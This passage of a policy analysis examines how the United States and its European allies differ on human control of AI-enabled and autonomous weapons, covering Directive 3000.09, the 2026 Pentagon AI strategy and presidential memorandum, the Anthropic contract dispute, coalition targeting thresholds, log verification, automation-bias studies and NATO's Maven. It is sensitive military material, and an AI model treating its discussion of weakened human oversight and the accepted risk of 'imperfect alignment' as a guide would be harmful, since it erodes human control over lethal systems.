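In June 2026 a defence official, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, offered the more reassuring claim that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, which sets out how to get approval for weapons that select and engage targets on their own.

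"Meaningful human control" sounds stricter than a requirement for human judgment. Campaigners introduced the phrase in the early 2010s, generally to mean that a person should understand the weapon and its surroundings, be able to foresee its effects, and have the time and means to intervene. In a paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, the United States argued that judgment doesn't require manual control of a weapon and can consist of wider decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. On this view, an operator who watches a screen and presses a button may exercise less judgment than a commander who decides carefully where to send an autonomous weapon.

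The European allies lean towards the language of control, but their published positions differ:

- **Britain** uses more than one phrase. The defence ministry's 2024 rules on AI refer to "appropriate human oversight", while its broader policy speaks of meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes both. Britain has also argued that existing law is sufficient and that no new treaty is necessary.
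- **Germany**'s governing parties agreed in 2021 to reject lethal autonomous weapons that are completely beyond human control and to work for an international ban on them.
- **France** accepted the advice of its defence ethics committee in 2021. It renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons but kept the option of partially autonomous ones. The first category is narrow, and covers machines that could change their own rules or mission without human approval.
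- **The Netherlands** supports meaningful human control, but its official advisers have interpreted the phrase broadly. In their view, people can exercise that control when they choose the target type, weapon and area, even if nobody can stop the weapon after launch.

In 2022 Germany, France, the Netherlands and four other European states proposed that governments outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons.

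A commander might send an autonomous drone to search a 10-by-10-kilometre area of desert for missile launchers and destroy any it finds within two hours. The United States could approve this after a review, because the commander has decided where, when and what to attack. The drone is not among the weapons France renounced, and on the Dutch advisers' reading the commander may have exercised meaningful human control before launch. Germany would have trouble calling the drone completely beyond human control. Britain would ask whether the human involvement suited the context, and might well decide that it did in an empty desert.

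Different phrases therefore don't always mean different rules. The Cove calls the American, British and NATO wordings "siblings", all resting on the same law of war, and finds the real differences in procedures, training and record-keeping. This makes the transatlantic dispute look less serious, but it also poses a problem for premise 3. If the drone could satisfy all five governments, their shared preference for human control wouldn't give any of them a reason to withhold help. Disagreement would be more likely if the commander sent the same drone into a town, where each government would have to decide how much human involvement was enough.

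Australia has not adopted any of the phrases in its published doctrine. Its defence AI policy of March 2026 requires lawful use, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls, but sets no operational standard for a commander who receives an AI recommendation. According to The Cove, Australian commanders in practice work to whatever standard a partner has built into its targeting tool. The article cites no operation as evidence, but if the claim is accurate, it is what the rival hypothesis predicts when one system has to serve several nations.

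Directive 3000.09 also leaves a gap for targeting software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that people usually read the directive as applying to the drone or missile that delivers the force. It argues that the rules should also cover any software that selects targets and directs weapons without further human intervention. Just Security takes the more cautious view that the definitions need an update but not an overhaul. Even the CSIS definition might not cover the ranking software in the hypothetical strike, because an officer approves its recommendation. NATO's principles cover that software but set no minimum for the officer's involvement, while the more detailed American rules focus on the weapon.

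### How American policy changed in 2026

Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI strategy in January 2026. Besides requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use", it called for an "AI-first" force and for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. It also told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This bears directly on *G*, the military gain from removing constraints, because the Pentagon considered speed valuable enough to accept some additional risk that its AI would behave in unintended ways.

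The requirement soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude model American forces were already using. The company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The administration cancelled Anthropic's federal contracts, calling the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

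Experts interviewed for *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) had no doubt that the dispute shaped the memorandum Trump signed on 5 June. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), Trump ordered agencies to adopt AI faster and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, though temporary waivers are available. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or change it without the government's approval.

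Agencies must also make sure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". "Controllable" here means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. This requirement is close to NATO's governability principle and weaker than a requirement for human approval. For example, a network that attacked ten targets on its own could still be controllable if someone was watching and could stop it before the eleventh.

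The memorandum mentions allies only once, where it directs the secretary of state to develop a strategy for working with them against foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness, and to share intelligence findings with them where appropriate. Trump also called for interoperable AI, but among American agencies. Part of the policy is classified, so allies may not be able to read all the rules the United States is following.

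The memorandum also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. Tan reports that the government had not published a new version by late September, and none appears to have come out since. It is unclear whether the Pentagon is late or has issued the directive privately. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the latest public statement of how much human judgment the United States requires, and allies can't know whether the revision will keep that requirement.

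Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to use these weapons at scale. Hegseth announced the plans on 30 September, and the command would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a nominee to lead it and aims for a first working capability by October 2027. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

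The command's approved mission is to work with industry to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems rapidly. As Vincent quotes it, the mission mentions neither allies nor human judgment. The omission doesn't prove much, because a mission statement is a poor guide to operating rules. Funding is better evidence of priorities. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's existing group for autonomous warfare had a budget of $225 million when it began in late 2025 and a budget request of about $54 billion for 2027.

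### The Senate's proposed rules

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules that would put more of this into law, as part of its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the Republican majority accepted language largely written by two senior Democrats. The military would have to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", and its systems would have to provide:

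- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data to do it
- a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safes that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of each target

The committee would also create a database of failures and near misses and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. But it largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

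The target records would be valuable to an ally because they could help show whether an officer had any real basis for approving a strike. But the information would go to American officials. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon would report incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress. The committee also kept the word "appropriate" without saying how much judgment that means, and it gave much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds.

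The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. If Congress enacts these rules, the United States will have a firmer standard than NATO does, but the pressure for it will have come mainly from domestic politics. Neither report mentions lobbying by allies.

### The transatlantic divergence

ICDS gives the clearest European account of the change. According to its brief, allies on both sides of the Atlantic had been moving towards common principles under American leadership. The Europeans assumed that Washington would stay within that consensus and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from it would continue to comply. Then competition with China led Washington to "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's strategy. The United States now prioritises speed and rejects regulatory limits, while Europeans focus on adopting AI in a safe, transparent and accountable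 way.

The description fits the votes, the refusal in A Coruña and the January strategy. It fits Memorandum 11 less well, because Trump kept testing, commanders' accountability, and reliability and controllability, which resemble two of NATO's principles. Washington has not renounced the six principles. The divergence is clearer in what the United States will agree to internationally and how much risk it will accept for speed than in the qualities it seeks in its own systems.

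The United States also moved away from its European allies, even though it needed European bases and shared commitments with European governments. This counts against the main argument. The rival hypothesis isn't fully supported either, because most European governments kept voting for international rules.

### Who could call something a breach

A standard is useful to an ally only if someone can decide whether a partner has met it. The existing texts mostly leave that decision to the partner:

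| Text | Status | Who judges whether a state complies |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles | Political commitment | Each member, for its own systems |
| Political Declaration | Non-binding | Each endorsing state |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Pentagon officials |
| Memorandum 11 | Presidential order | Heads of American agencies and White House officials |
| Senate committee's rules | Proposed law | Pentagon officials, with reports to Congress |

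An ally can still make its own accusation that a partner has breached a principle. If the partner used a targeting program that nobody could turn off, the ally could reasonably call that a breach of the governability principle, and few would disagree. If the partner replaced the underlying model and used the new one in combat without testing it, the ally would have a fair case under the reliability principle. But the partner could answer that it had done the tests and that the results were secret.

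The case of an officer who has a few seconds for each target is much harder. The ally could argue that a few seconds do not allow an appropriate level of judgment and care. The partner could reply that they were enough because the officer was experienced and the target was a missile launcher in open country. NATO has no body that rules on such disputes, and any formal finding against the United States would need American agreement because the alliance decides by consensus.

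Outsiders would also have trouble learning the facts. Nine months after the 2023 update of Directive 3000.09, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. The public could not tell which weapons had been reviewed or whether any had failed.

Gallego's letter to Hegseth suggests how an ally might react, though it is not conclusive. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or to civilian deaths in a country that hosts American forces, and that the United States could lose "access, basing, or overflight rights" as a result. He said an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause such an incident. He asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. About a week later, he told NOTUS that he had not received a reply.

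This version of the interoperability argument comes from inside American politics and doesn't depend on premise 3. A government whose own citizens had died in an accident would not need to cite a NATO principle before closing a base. Weaker safeguards would make *p* larger than *q* by making accidents more likely. The weakness of Gallego's version is that allies might apply pressure only after people had died. Until then, the Pentagon would have to act on a risk that it may consider small. Gallego cites no case in which an ally has withdrawn access because of an autonomous weapon.

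## Running one system under several nations' rules, and checking that it obeys

To object to a partner's AI before an accident happens, an ally has to know how the system works and how people use it. Premise 4 assumes the ally can find this out. If the partner helps, the ally can learn a good deal, including which targets the system may attack and who approved each strike. Engineers could also build a shared system that enforces several countries' limits at once. But even a cooperative partner would struggle to prove that its officers really evaluate the software's recommendations, and any partner can cite secrecy rules as an acceptable reason not to try.

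### One truck under three rules

Oktenli asks whose threshold applies when allies with different rules operate the same kill chain at machine speed. Suppose three allies share a network that guards an outpost, and a truck carrying long tubes stops nine kilometres away. The radar that spots it belongs to a country that requires an officer to authorise each strike. The nearest weapon is a drone that circles until it receives a target, then dives into it. The country that owns the drone permits autonomous strikes inside a pre-approved area. The troops in the outpost come from a third country, which treats such a strike as routine self-defence. If the tubes are rocket launchers, they could fire within 30 seconds, but an officer would need about a minute to study the video.

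| Country | Its rule | Truck inside the approved area | Truck 300 metres outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval country (radar) | An officer authorises each strike | Wait for the officer | Wait for the officer |
| Box country (drone) | Autonomous strikes only inside the area | Strike | Don't strike |
| Self-defence country (troops) | No specific authorisation against a threat to its forces | Strike | Strike |

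Moving the truck 300 metres reverses the box country's answer but leaves the other two unchanged, so the three rules differ in more than strictness.

Suppose the network strikes and the tubes turn out to be irrigation pipes. Oktenli names three parties that might be responsible: the state whose weapon struck, the state whose sensors and data cued it, and the commander whose network configuration set the threshold. In its defence, the box country could say that its drone attacked the target it received, inside an approved area. The approval country could say that it supplied only a radar track and would have insisted on an officer. The commander could say that all three governments had accepted the network's settings. Before a court could divide the blame, investigators would have to work out which rule the system had applied. When NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024, it listed accountability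 in human-machine teaming among the issues that needed its attention.

Oktenli argues that the coalition commander cannot settle the matter, because allies spread a kill chain across autonomous systems so that it can run faster than a commander deliberates. NATO's targeting doctrine, by contrast, is a phased process built around the commander's decisions. Oktenli is right about the moment of the strike, but the commander still makes an important decision hours or days earlier by choosing the network's settings. A coalition could agree in advance that whoever chooses the settings is accountable for them.

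Networks like this are closer to being built. NATO plans to line its borders with Russia and Russia's allies with sensors and AI-assisted drones, according to TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*. Australia, Britain and the United States have already controlled one another's autonomous craft in naval exercises.

### Declaring a threshold to the software

Oktenli proposes four measures:

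1. Before it joins a shared system, each state declares its authority threshold in a form the software can read.
2. The system defaults to the most restrictive threshold that any participant has declared.
3. The system logs which threshold it applied at the moment of action.
4. Allies rehearse disagreements over thresholds in their exercises.

In the example, the software would check the truck against all three declarations. Inside the approved area, it would ask an officer and hold fire until the officer answered. Outside the area, it would hold fire even if the officer approved, because one country's rule forbids strikes there. The combined rule is therefore stricter than any of the three national rules, and no government chose it.

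If *A*, *B* and *C* are the sets of strikes that the three countries permit, Oktenli's default allows only the strikes in all three, *A* ∩ *B* ∩ *C*. If the network instead acted on whichever rule was loosest, as Oktenli fears, it would allow every strike in *A* ∪ *B* ∪ *C*. Under the default, adding a country can only shrink the set of allowed strikes or leave it unchanged. If ten countries each ruled out a different 5 percent of possible strikes, the network would rule out half of them. A coalition could soften this by applying only the rules of the countries that contribute to a given strike.

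Someone would also have to write the declarations, and "appropriate levels of human judgment" is harder to put into software than a map coordinate. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, find similar disagreements over terms between services, agencies and countries. Two governments might both declare "human approval required" when one means approval by a trained officer who has watched the video and the other means approval by anyone with access to the button. The software would treat their rules as identical.

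Even so, the attempt would be useful, because governments would have to settle in peacetime some of the questions they now leave vague, and their allies would at least see which ones they couldn't settle.

### Other ways to combine the rules

A coalition could instead apply the rule of the country whose weapon fires. This is close to how caveats and the red card already work, and it makes one state clearly answerable. In the example, the drone would attack the truck inside the approved area without requesting approval, so the approval country's radar would have helped start a strike that its own rules forbid. A strict owner would also be easy to get around, as Short's staff showed over Kosovo. A network could do this in milliseconds by assigning each urgent target to the most permissive weapon in range.

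Applying the commander's rule would give everyone a single setting, which is simpler to build and train on. But a government might then have to answer for strikes made under a threshold that it had not chosen and its parliament had not approved. Few allies have been willing to give up that much control over their forces.

The last option is to keep the network in separate national segments, with each country deciding what crosses to the others and for what purpose. The Atlantic Council recommends a similar arrangement for intelligence and surveillance: a shared cloud in which allies keep ownership of their data. The approval country could then release the radar track as a warning, so that the troops could take cover, but not as a target for an autonomous strike. Germany tried to limit the use of its aerial pictures in Afghanistan in this way. But once software has merged a radar track with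 a drone's video, the radar's contribution is hard to remove. Even if the track were released only as a warning, the troops in the outpost would still know where the truck was.

Of these options, Oktenli's default protects the cautious ally best, which is also why its partners have the most reason to resist it.

### Delay and the temptation to leave

The chief objection is delay. The officer in the example needs a minute, and the rockets could launch in half that time, so people in the outpost could die if the system waits for a person by default. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* made the broader point that faster warfare leaves allied leaders less time to decide whether to use force.

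Allies could agree on exceptions in advance, although they would still argue about thresholds. Germany and the Netherlands operate Patriot, an American air-defence system that can engage incoming missiles automatically, so countries that insist on human control already accept some automatic defence. An exception for rockets in flight would be narrow and probably uncontroversial, but one for trucks that might be about to launch rockets would come close to adopting the self-defence country's rule for everyone.

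A permissive ally might also leave the shared network whenever the default got in its way and fire using its own sensors, or it could ask the strict ally to leave. Either way it would give up the strict ally's radar, which would deter it only if the radar were worth more to it than the lost minute. This is a smaller case of the inequality from the start. If the software logged every disconnection, the strict ally would know when its partner had gone ahead alone, but could not prevent it.

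The strict ally may be more likely to stay and loosen its declaration. Exercises could encourage this, since all participants would see whose rule kept slowing the response. A measure meant to protect cautious countries might then lead them to loosen their rules, as the rival hypothesis predicts.

In Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), Oktenli warns that a rival could probe for differences between allies' rules by staging provocations that one country's systems would answer and another's would not. Oktenli also proposes that allies publish national authority profiles, which would set out what their systems may do alone, when a person must review an action and how to recall it. Published profiles would reveal those differences to a rival without any probing. Allies could exchange the profiles in secret, but then parliaments and outside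 lawyers could not examine them.

Another of the article's proposals avoids most of these difficulties. Allies would adopt a common, tested procedure for halting any system in the coalition, whichever country it belongs to. They would not need to agree on when a machine may fire, and an ally could check the procedure simply by trying it.

### What a partner could inspect

A declared threshold is a statement of what a system should do. To find out what it actually does, an ally could ask for several kinds of evidence:

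| Evidence | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | How often the system was right about the targets in the test | Other terrain, enemy deception and later updates |
| Weapon reviews | Why the partner's lawyers consider the weapon lawful | Whether the ally's lawyers would agree, and often the software that recommends targets |
| Design documents | What data, limits and approval steps the engineers intended | Settings that commanders changed in the field |
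| Operator interfaces | What an officer can see, question and reject | How tired or rushed the officer is in combat |
| Engagement logs | The target, software version, threshold and approval | Whether the officer had time to judge |
| Joint trials | How the system and its crew perform in front of allies | How they perform when the allies have gone home |

Coalition partners would most obviously ask each other for test results, but there is no standard test for targeting systems. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* says there is no "master" dataset for measuring an AI system's general performance. A partner that reported 95 percent accuracy might have tested only on tanks in open desert. Systems can also fail when they are combined in ways nobody tested. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe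 how interactions between the parts of a battle-management system can produce behaviour that no one programmed, including inaccurate targeting.

An update can make earlier tests and Article 36 reviews worthless. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) discusses these reviews because battlefield technology now changes faster than militaries do. A partial remedy is to attach each test report to a digital fingerprint of the exact software tested. If the software in the field has a different fingerprint, the ally knows that the report no longer applies, but not whether the new version is worse.

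Fingerprints could also protect engagement logs. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed this for a future treaty on autonomous weapons. A state would keep the full record of each strike secret but promptly hand over its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the record. If someone later challenged the strike, the state would release the record, and inspectors could recalculate the code to confirm that nobody had altered the record. This would catch a government that rewrote its logs after a scandal, but it would not detect unlogged strikes or logs that were misleading from the start.

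More recent research has focused on much larger systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) examined how states could check one another's use of AI in data centres with thousands of advanced chips. It found that several independent methods could eventually work, including security features in the chips and protection for whistleblowers, but that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of them. These methods could help an ally confirm which model a partner was running on a large server. They are less suited to checking a small program on a drone, and security features in chips cannot record whether an officer was paying attention.

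Logs are also more informative if someone compares them with what happened on the ground. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises Britain's defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm while it plans for autonomous targeting. Overton writes for a campaign group, Action on Armed Violence, but the criticism is relevant whether or not one supports the plans, because reviewers can't find a pattern of mistakes in a log of approvals if nobody has recorded the mistakes.

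Joint trials probably give an ally the best view, because its own officers can watch or take part. In February 2026 more than 200 people from Australia, Britain and the United States tested about thirty autonomous capabilities off Australia's east coast, including a live strike by an attack drone. Participants in such a trial can press the stop button themselves. But the organisers choose the scenario, and a crew that knows its allies are watching will tend to follow the manual.

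### Whether the officer is really deciding

Most of this evidence concerns the machine. Human control also depends on whether people reject bad recommendations, and experiments give some reason for doubt.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave volunteers a simulated drone and a difficult memory task. The volunteers saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures without its mark, judged whether it showed an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the volunteers could change their minds. They reversed themselves in most of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

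The volunteers were not soldiers. They were unsure of their own memories, and in that situation it's often sensible to listen to a second opinion. But an officer with a blurred image and ten seconds to decide may be similarly unsure.

Knowing more about AI seems to affect how far people defer to it, but does not always make them defer less. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers are similar, a short introductory course could lead them to rely on AI too much, so an ally should ask what a partner's training covers as well as whether it exists.

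In March 2003 an American Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men aboard. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. Their training had not prepared them well to recognise false alarms. A log of the engagement would have shown that a trained crew decided to fire under a recognised rule. The accident also supports the claim in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) that military AI creates more room for human error rather than an entirely new kind of weakness.

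Allies could directly measure how much officers defer to the system by planting errors. Airports already test security screeners this way, with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether the screeners notice. In a joint exercise, organisers could add false recommendations to the real ones and count how many of the false ones officers reject.

Suppose the software is right 90 percent of the time. One officer approves 98 percent of the sound recommendations and 90 percent of the false ones. Just under 91 percent of the strikes this officer approves are sound, which is barely better than the software alone. A second officer approves 95 percent of the sound recommendations but only 10 percent of the false ones, so almost 99 percent of the approved strikes are sound. Both officers' logs would look alike because they consist mostly of approvals, so only their responses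 to the planted errors would reveal the difference.

This would be a better standard for an ally to demand than a minimum number of seconds per target, because it measures whether the review works without requiring the partner to reveal how the software works. But officers may be more alert in an exercise than after weeks of war.

### NATO's Maven

NATO's own targeting software is the natural place to look for these checks, because many nations use it. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations. NATO completed the purchase six months after first stating its requirements. It said the system would use large language models and other tools to help combine intelligence, choose targets, follow events on the battlefield and plan operations.

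NATO's version became usable quickly. *Melting the frozen middle*, a November 2026 Forces News report, says it reached initial operating capability earlier that year. All 32 members have access, everyone in Allied Command Operations can use it, and NATO expects to extend it to the rest of the organisation. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that Colonel Arnel David, the American who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, described its adoption rate as record-breaking.

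Maven only recommends targets, so it raises a milder form of Oktenli's problem. A German and an American officer could look at the same recommendation and disagree about how much checking it needs. Unless NATO sets a common minimum, how much checking a recommendation gets depends on who is on duty.

Formal authority over NATO's version of Maven is fairly clear. General Alexus Grynkewich, the American who commands Allied Command Operations, has made expanding it a priority. NATO's targeting doctrine applies to NATO operations, and each government keeps its caveats. But American forces use a separate version under American rules, so an ally satisfied with how NATO uses Maven has learned little about how the United States used it against Iran.

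Members' officers can use the software and see its output, but it is less clear what their governments can inspect. Access doesn't necessarily let them examine training data, test results or the share of recommendations that officers reject, and NATO does not appear to have published any of these. Forces News compares Maven to a smartphone that can run apps from many sources. This is convenient for users, but each new app could add a model that needs its own tests, so a member would have to keep inspecting after it had approved the platform.

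The security accreditation that CSET reported doesn't fill this gap, because accreditors judge whether a system protects classified information. A system can do that and still mistake a farm lorry for a missile launcher. The review board's planned certificate also wouldn't show how officers use the system in practice. CSIS adds that NATO has no way to enforce AI standards on its members.

Some officers still resist Maven, but apparently not because of its safeguards. David told Forces News that senior commanders support it, while the "frozen middle", his own peers, would rather stick with PowerPoint. He called that attitude dangerous. The success of the rollout seems to depend on how many people adopt Maven, but an ally concerned about human control would also want to know how often its users disagree with it.

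### Evidence that allies may not share

In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who is one of NATO's senior intelligence officials, listed what allies need to know about intelligence that AI has processed. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) quotes the list, which begins with "whose model produced it, on what training data, with what documented assumptions". Wentling (2026), in *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*, adds the confidence threshold and the context. The list is close to what an ally would need to ask to test premise 4. Lynch was speaking about satellite imagery and other geospatial intelligence, not Maven, and he presented these as questions that NATO still had to work out how to answer.

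He also said that the allies share commercial data mostly through exceptions and workarounds, and that NATO needs new classification guides and rules on what it may release to whom. He proposed a common AI model and interface for the whole alliance. That would make inspection easier, since the allies would have one model to examine instead of dozens, but any flaw in that model would affect all of them.

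NATO's commander for transformation, the French admiral Pierre Vandier, made a similar complaint in November. Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) reports him as saying that outdated security policies limit the allies' ability to share classified information and so hold back NATO's use of AI. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet that has an interest in publicizing NATO's troubles, and it took the remarks from another publication, Rapporteur. They are still believable, because other NATO officials have said much the same on the record. In November 2025 Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, said the alliance had enough sensors to track many air threats but their data sat in incompatible systems, and Inside Defense's *NATO official* (2025) quotes him as saying, "This is not a technical problem."

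The national rules behind this are numerous and often sound trivial. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for technology companies, studied European defence projects that handle information at the RESTRICTED level, the lowest grade of classified material. It found that companies had to repeat the same compliance work in one country after another, including for cloud hosting, encryption and staff clearances. Its members would profit from simpler rules, but the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank that sells no cloud services, came to a similar view. Breaking Defense's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) quotes the institute's finding that there is "little consensus on what constitutes 'sovereign' cloud" across NATO.

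DIGITALEUROPE wants countries to recognise one another's accredited systems where they offer comparable protection. This makes sense for encryption, but for targeting software it would mean accepting a partner's assurance instead of inspecting the system oneself. An ally should do that only if the two countries also have comparable standards for human control. The European Union and NATO are developing separate testing frameworks for military AI, and GLOBSEC's *AI and Allied Defence* warns that the two could diverge without anyone managing it. A supplier might then hold two certificates that an ally could not easily compare.

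Officials mostly want to change the secrecy rules so that data moves faster. According to La Lettre's *Les plans de Pierre Vandier pour le cloud de combat de l'Otan* (2026), Pierre Vandier presented plans to all 32 NATO members on 25 November for a combat cloud that should be operational in 2027. The cloud could carry the allies' threshold declarations and test reports as well as their radar tracks. If it carries only the tracks, the allies will depend more on one another's software without learning anything new about it.

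Secrecy also makes it harder to draw conclusions from a state's silence about its AI, which might otherwise support premise 4. If proving restraint were easy, every state with well-constrained AI would offer the proof, and an ally could treat silence as a bad sign without inspecting anyone. But a state with excellent safeguards may keep its test results secret so that an enemy can't learn how to fool the system. The ally can't tell that state from one with something to hide unless they first agree on evidence that is safe to share, such as a working halt procedure or the results of a planted-error test.

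## When losing allies costs more than keeping a constraint

Premise 5 is true when the allied help a government might lose by dropping a constraint on its AI is worth more than the military gain. Allies' help can be worth that much if their partner cannot replace it, but the allies must also be able to withstand the consequences of withholding it. Many of them depend on American intelligence, weapons and software, and in 2025 the United States used that kind of dependence to put pressure on Ukraine.

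### A condition with numbers

The inequality given earlier covered a single ally. When several allies help, a state keeps a constraint if

Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) × *Vᵢ* > *G*

For each partner *i*, *pᵢ* − *qᵢ* is how much removing the constraint raises the chance of refusal, and *Vᵢ* is the value of that partner's help. *G* is still the military gain from removing the constraint. This is an original illustration rather than a published model, and all its numbers are invented.

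Suppose a state would gain 5 by removing the human approval step from its targeting software, and access to one ally's airbase is worth 30 to it. If removing the step makes the ally 10 percentage points more likely to refuse access, the state expects to lose 3, so it removes the step. If the increase is 30 points, the expected loss is 9 and the state keeps the step. The expected loss equals the gain when the increase is just under 17 points.

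As before, an ally that can't tell whether the approval step is there exerts no pressure, because removing the step doesn't raise its chance of refusing. Weak checks can also change the result. An ally might be 30 points more likely to refuse if it found the step missing, but find this out only half the time. The average rise would be 15 points and the expected loss 4.5, so the state would remove the step even though the ally sincerely objects.

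In practice nobody can measure precisely what a military loses by keeping a constraint or by losing an ally, and this uncertainty probably biases decisions towards removing constraints. A headquarters can count how many more targets it processes each day without an approval step, but it may not find out what an ally's airbase was worth until the ally closes it.

### When a threat to refuse is believable

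An ally that helps may face court cases, angry voters or retaliation from the enemy, while one that refuses may lose intelligence, weapons or a say in the operation. Its threat to refuse is credible only if helping would hurt it more than refusing. The constraint also matters only if the ally would be willing to help with it in place.

Suppose helping costs an ally 2 if its partner's AI is constrained and 6 if it isn't. The ally's decision then depends on what a refusal would cost:

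| Cost of refusing | If the AI is constrained | If the AI is unconstrained | Pressure to keep the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Refuses | None |
| 4 | Helps | Refuses | Yes |
| 10 | Helps | Helps | None |

Spain acted like the ally in the top row when it refused the use of its bases for a war it considered illegal, since no change to American software would have made helping acceptable. The ally in the bottom row may dislike its partner's AI as much as the ally in the middle row does, but it depends too heavily on that partner to act on its dislike.

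Portugal was in a similar position in October 1973, when the United States wanted to airlift weapons to Israel. Most of America's European allies refused to let the aircraft use their bases or airspace, and the C-141 transports that flew most of the missions could not reach Israel without a stop. That left Lajes, a Portuguese airfield in the Azores. Portugal hesitated. In theory it had enormous leverage, but it was isolated, fighting colonial wars in Africa, and in need of American goodwill. It gave way after President Nixon sent its prime minister a blunt message.

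*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* explains that alliance scholars describe two fears that influence such decisions. A country may fear that an ally will abandon it in a crisis, or that the ally will drag it into an unwanted war. A country that mainly fears abandonment has a lot to lose by refusing. Countries that rely on the United States for protection against Russia have an obvious reason to fear abandonment.

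### The intelligence suspension in Ukraine

In late February 2025, President Trump and Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky argued on television in the Oval Office. The United States paused weapons deliveries and then, on 5 March, restricted intelligence sharing, according to Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms* (2025). In Dawn's *US suspends intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025), CIA director John Ratcliffe explained that Trump doubted Zelensky's commitment to the peace process.

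GZERO Media's *US cuts off intelligence sharing with Ukraine* pointed out that the intelligence cutoff would affect the battlefield immediately, unlike the weapons cutoff. An army can fire stockpiled shells for a while, but it needs current intelligence to warn of missile attacks. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington ended both cutoffs. The ceasefire also needed Moscow's agreement, as Associated Press' *US resumes military aid and intelligence sharing* noted, so Ukraine had given up less than it might seem.

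Later threats were less effective. That November the United States threatened to cut off intelligence and weapons again unless Ukraine accepted the framework of a 28-point peace plan within days, according to unnamed sources cited in Cyprus Mail's *US threatens to cut intel, weapons to press Ukraine into peace deal* (2025). The plan would have required Ukraine to give up more territory, limit the size of its army and stay out of NATO. A year later the war and the American efforts to negotiate a deal were still going on.

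In October 2026 Trump wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries because he blamed the attacks for high fuel prices in the United States. RBC-Ukraine's *US threatens to cut off intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2026), citing Axios, reports that Kyiv ignored about six requests and that American envoys warned it could lose access to US intelligence. Within days, Ukrainian drones ran into a speed limit on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network. ABC News' *Ukraine faces loss of key US-affiliated satellite support* (2026) reports that SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk said the US military, and ultimately Trump, decided any such limits.

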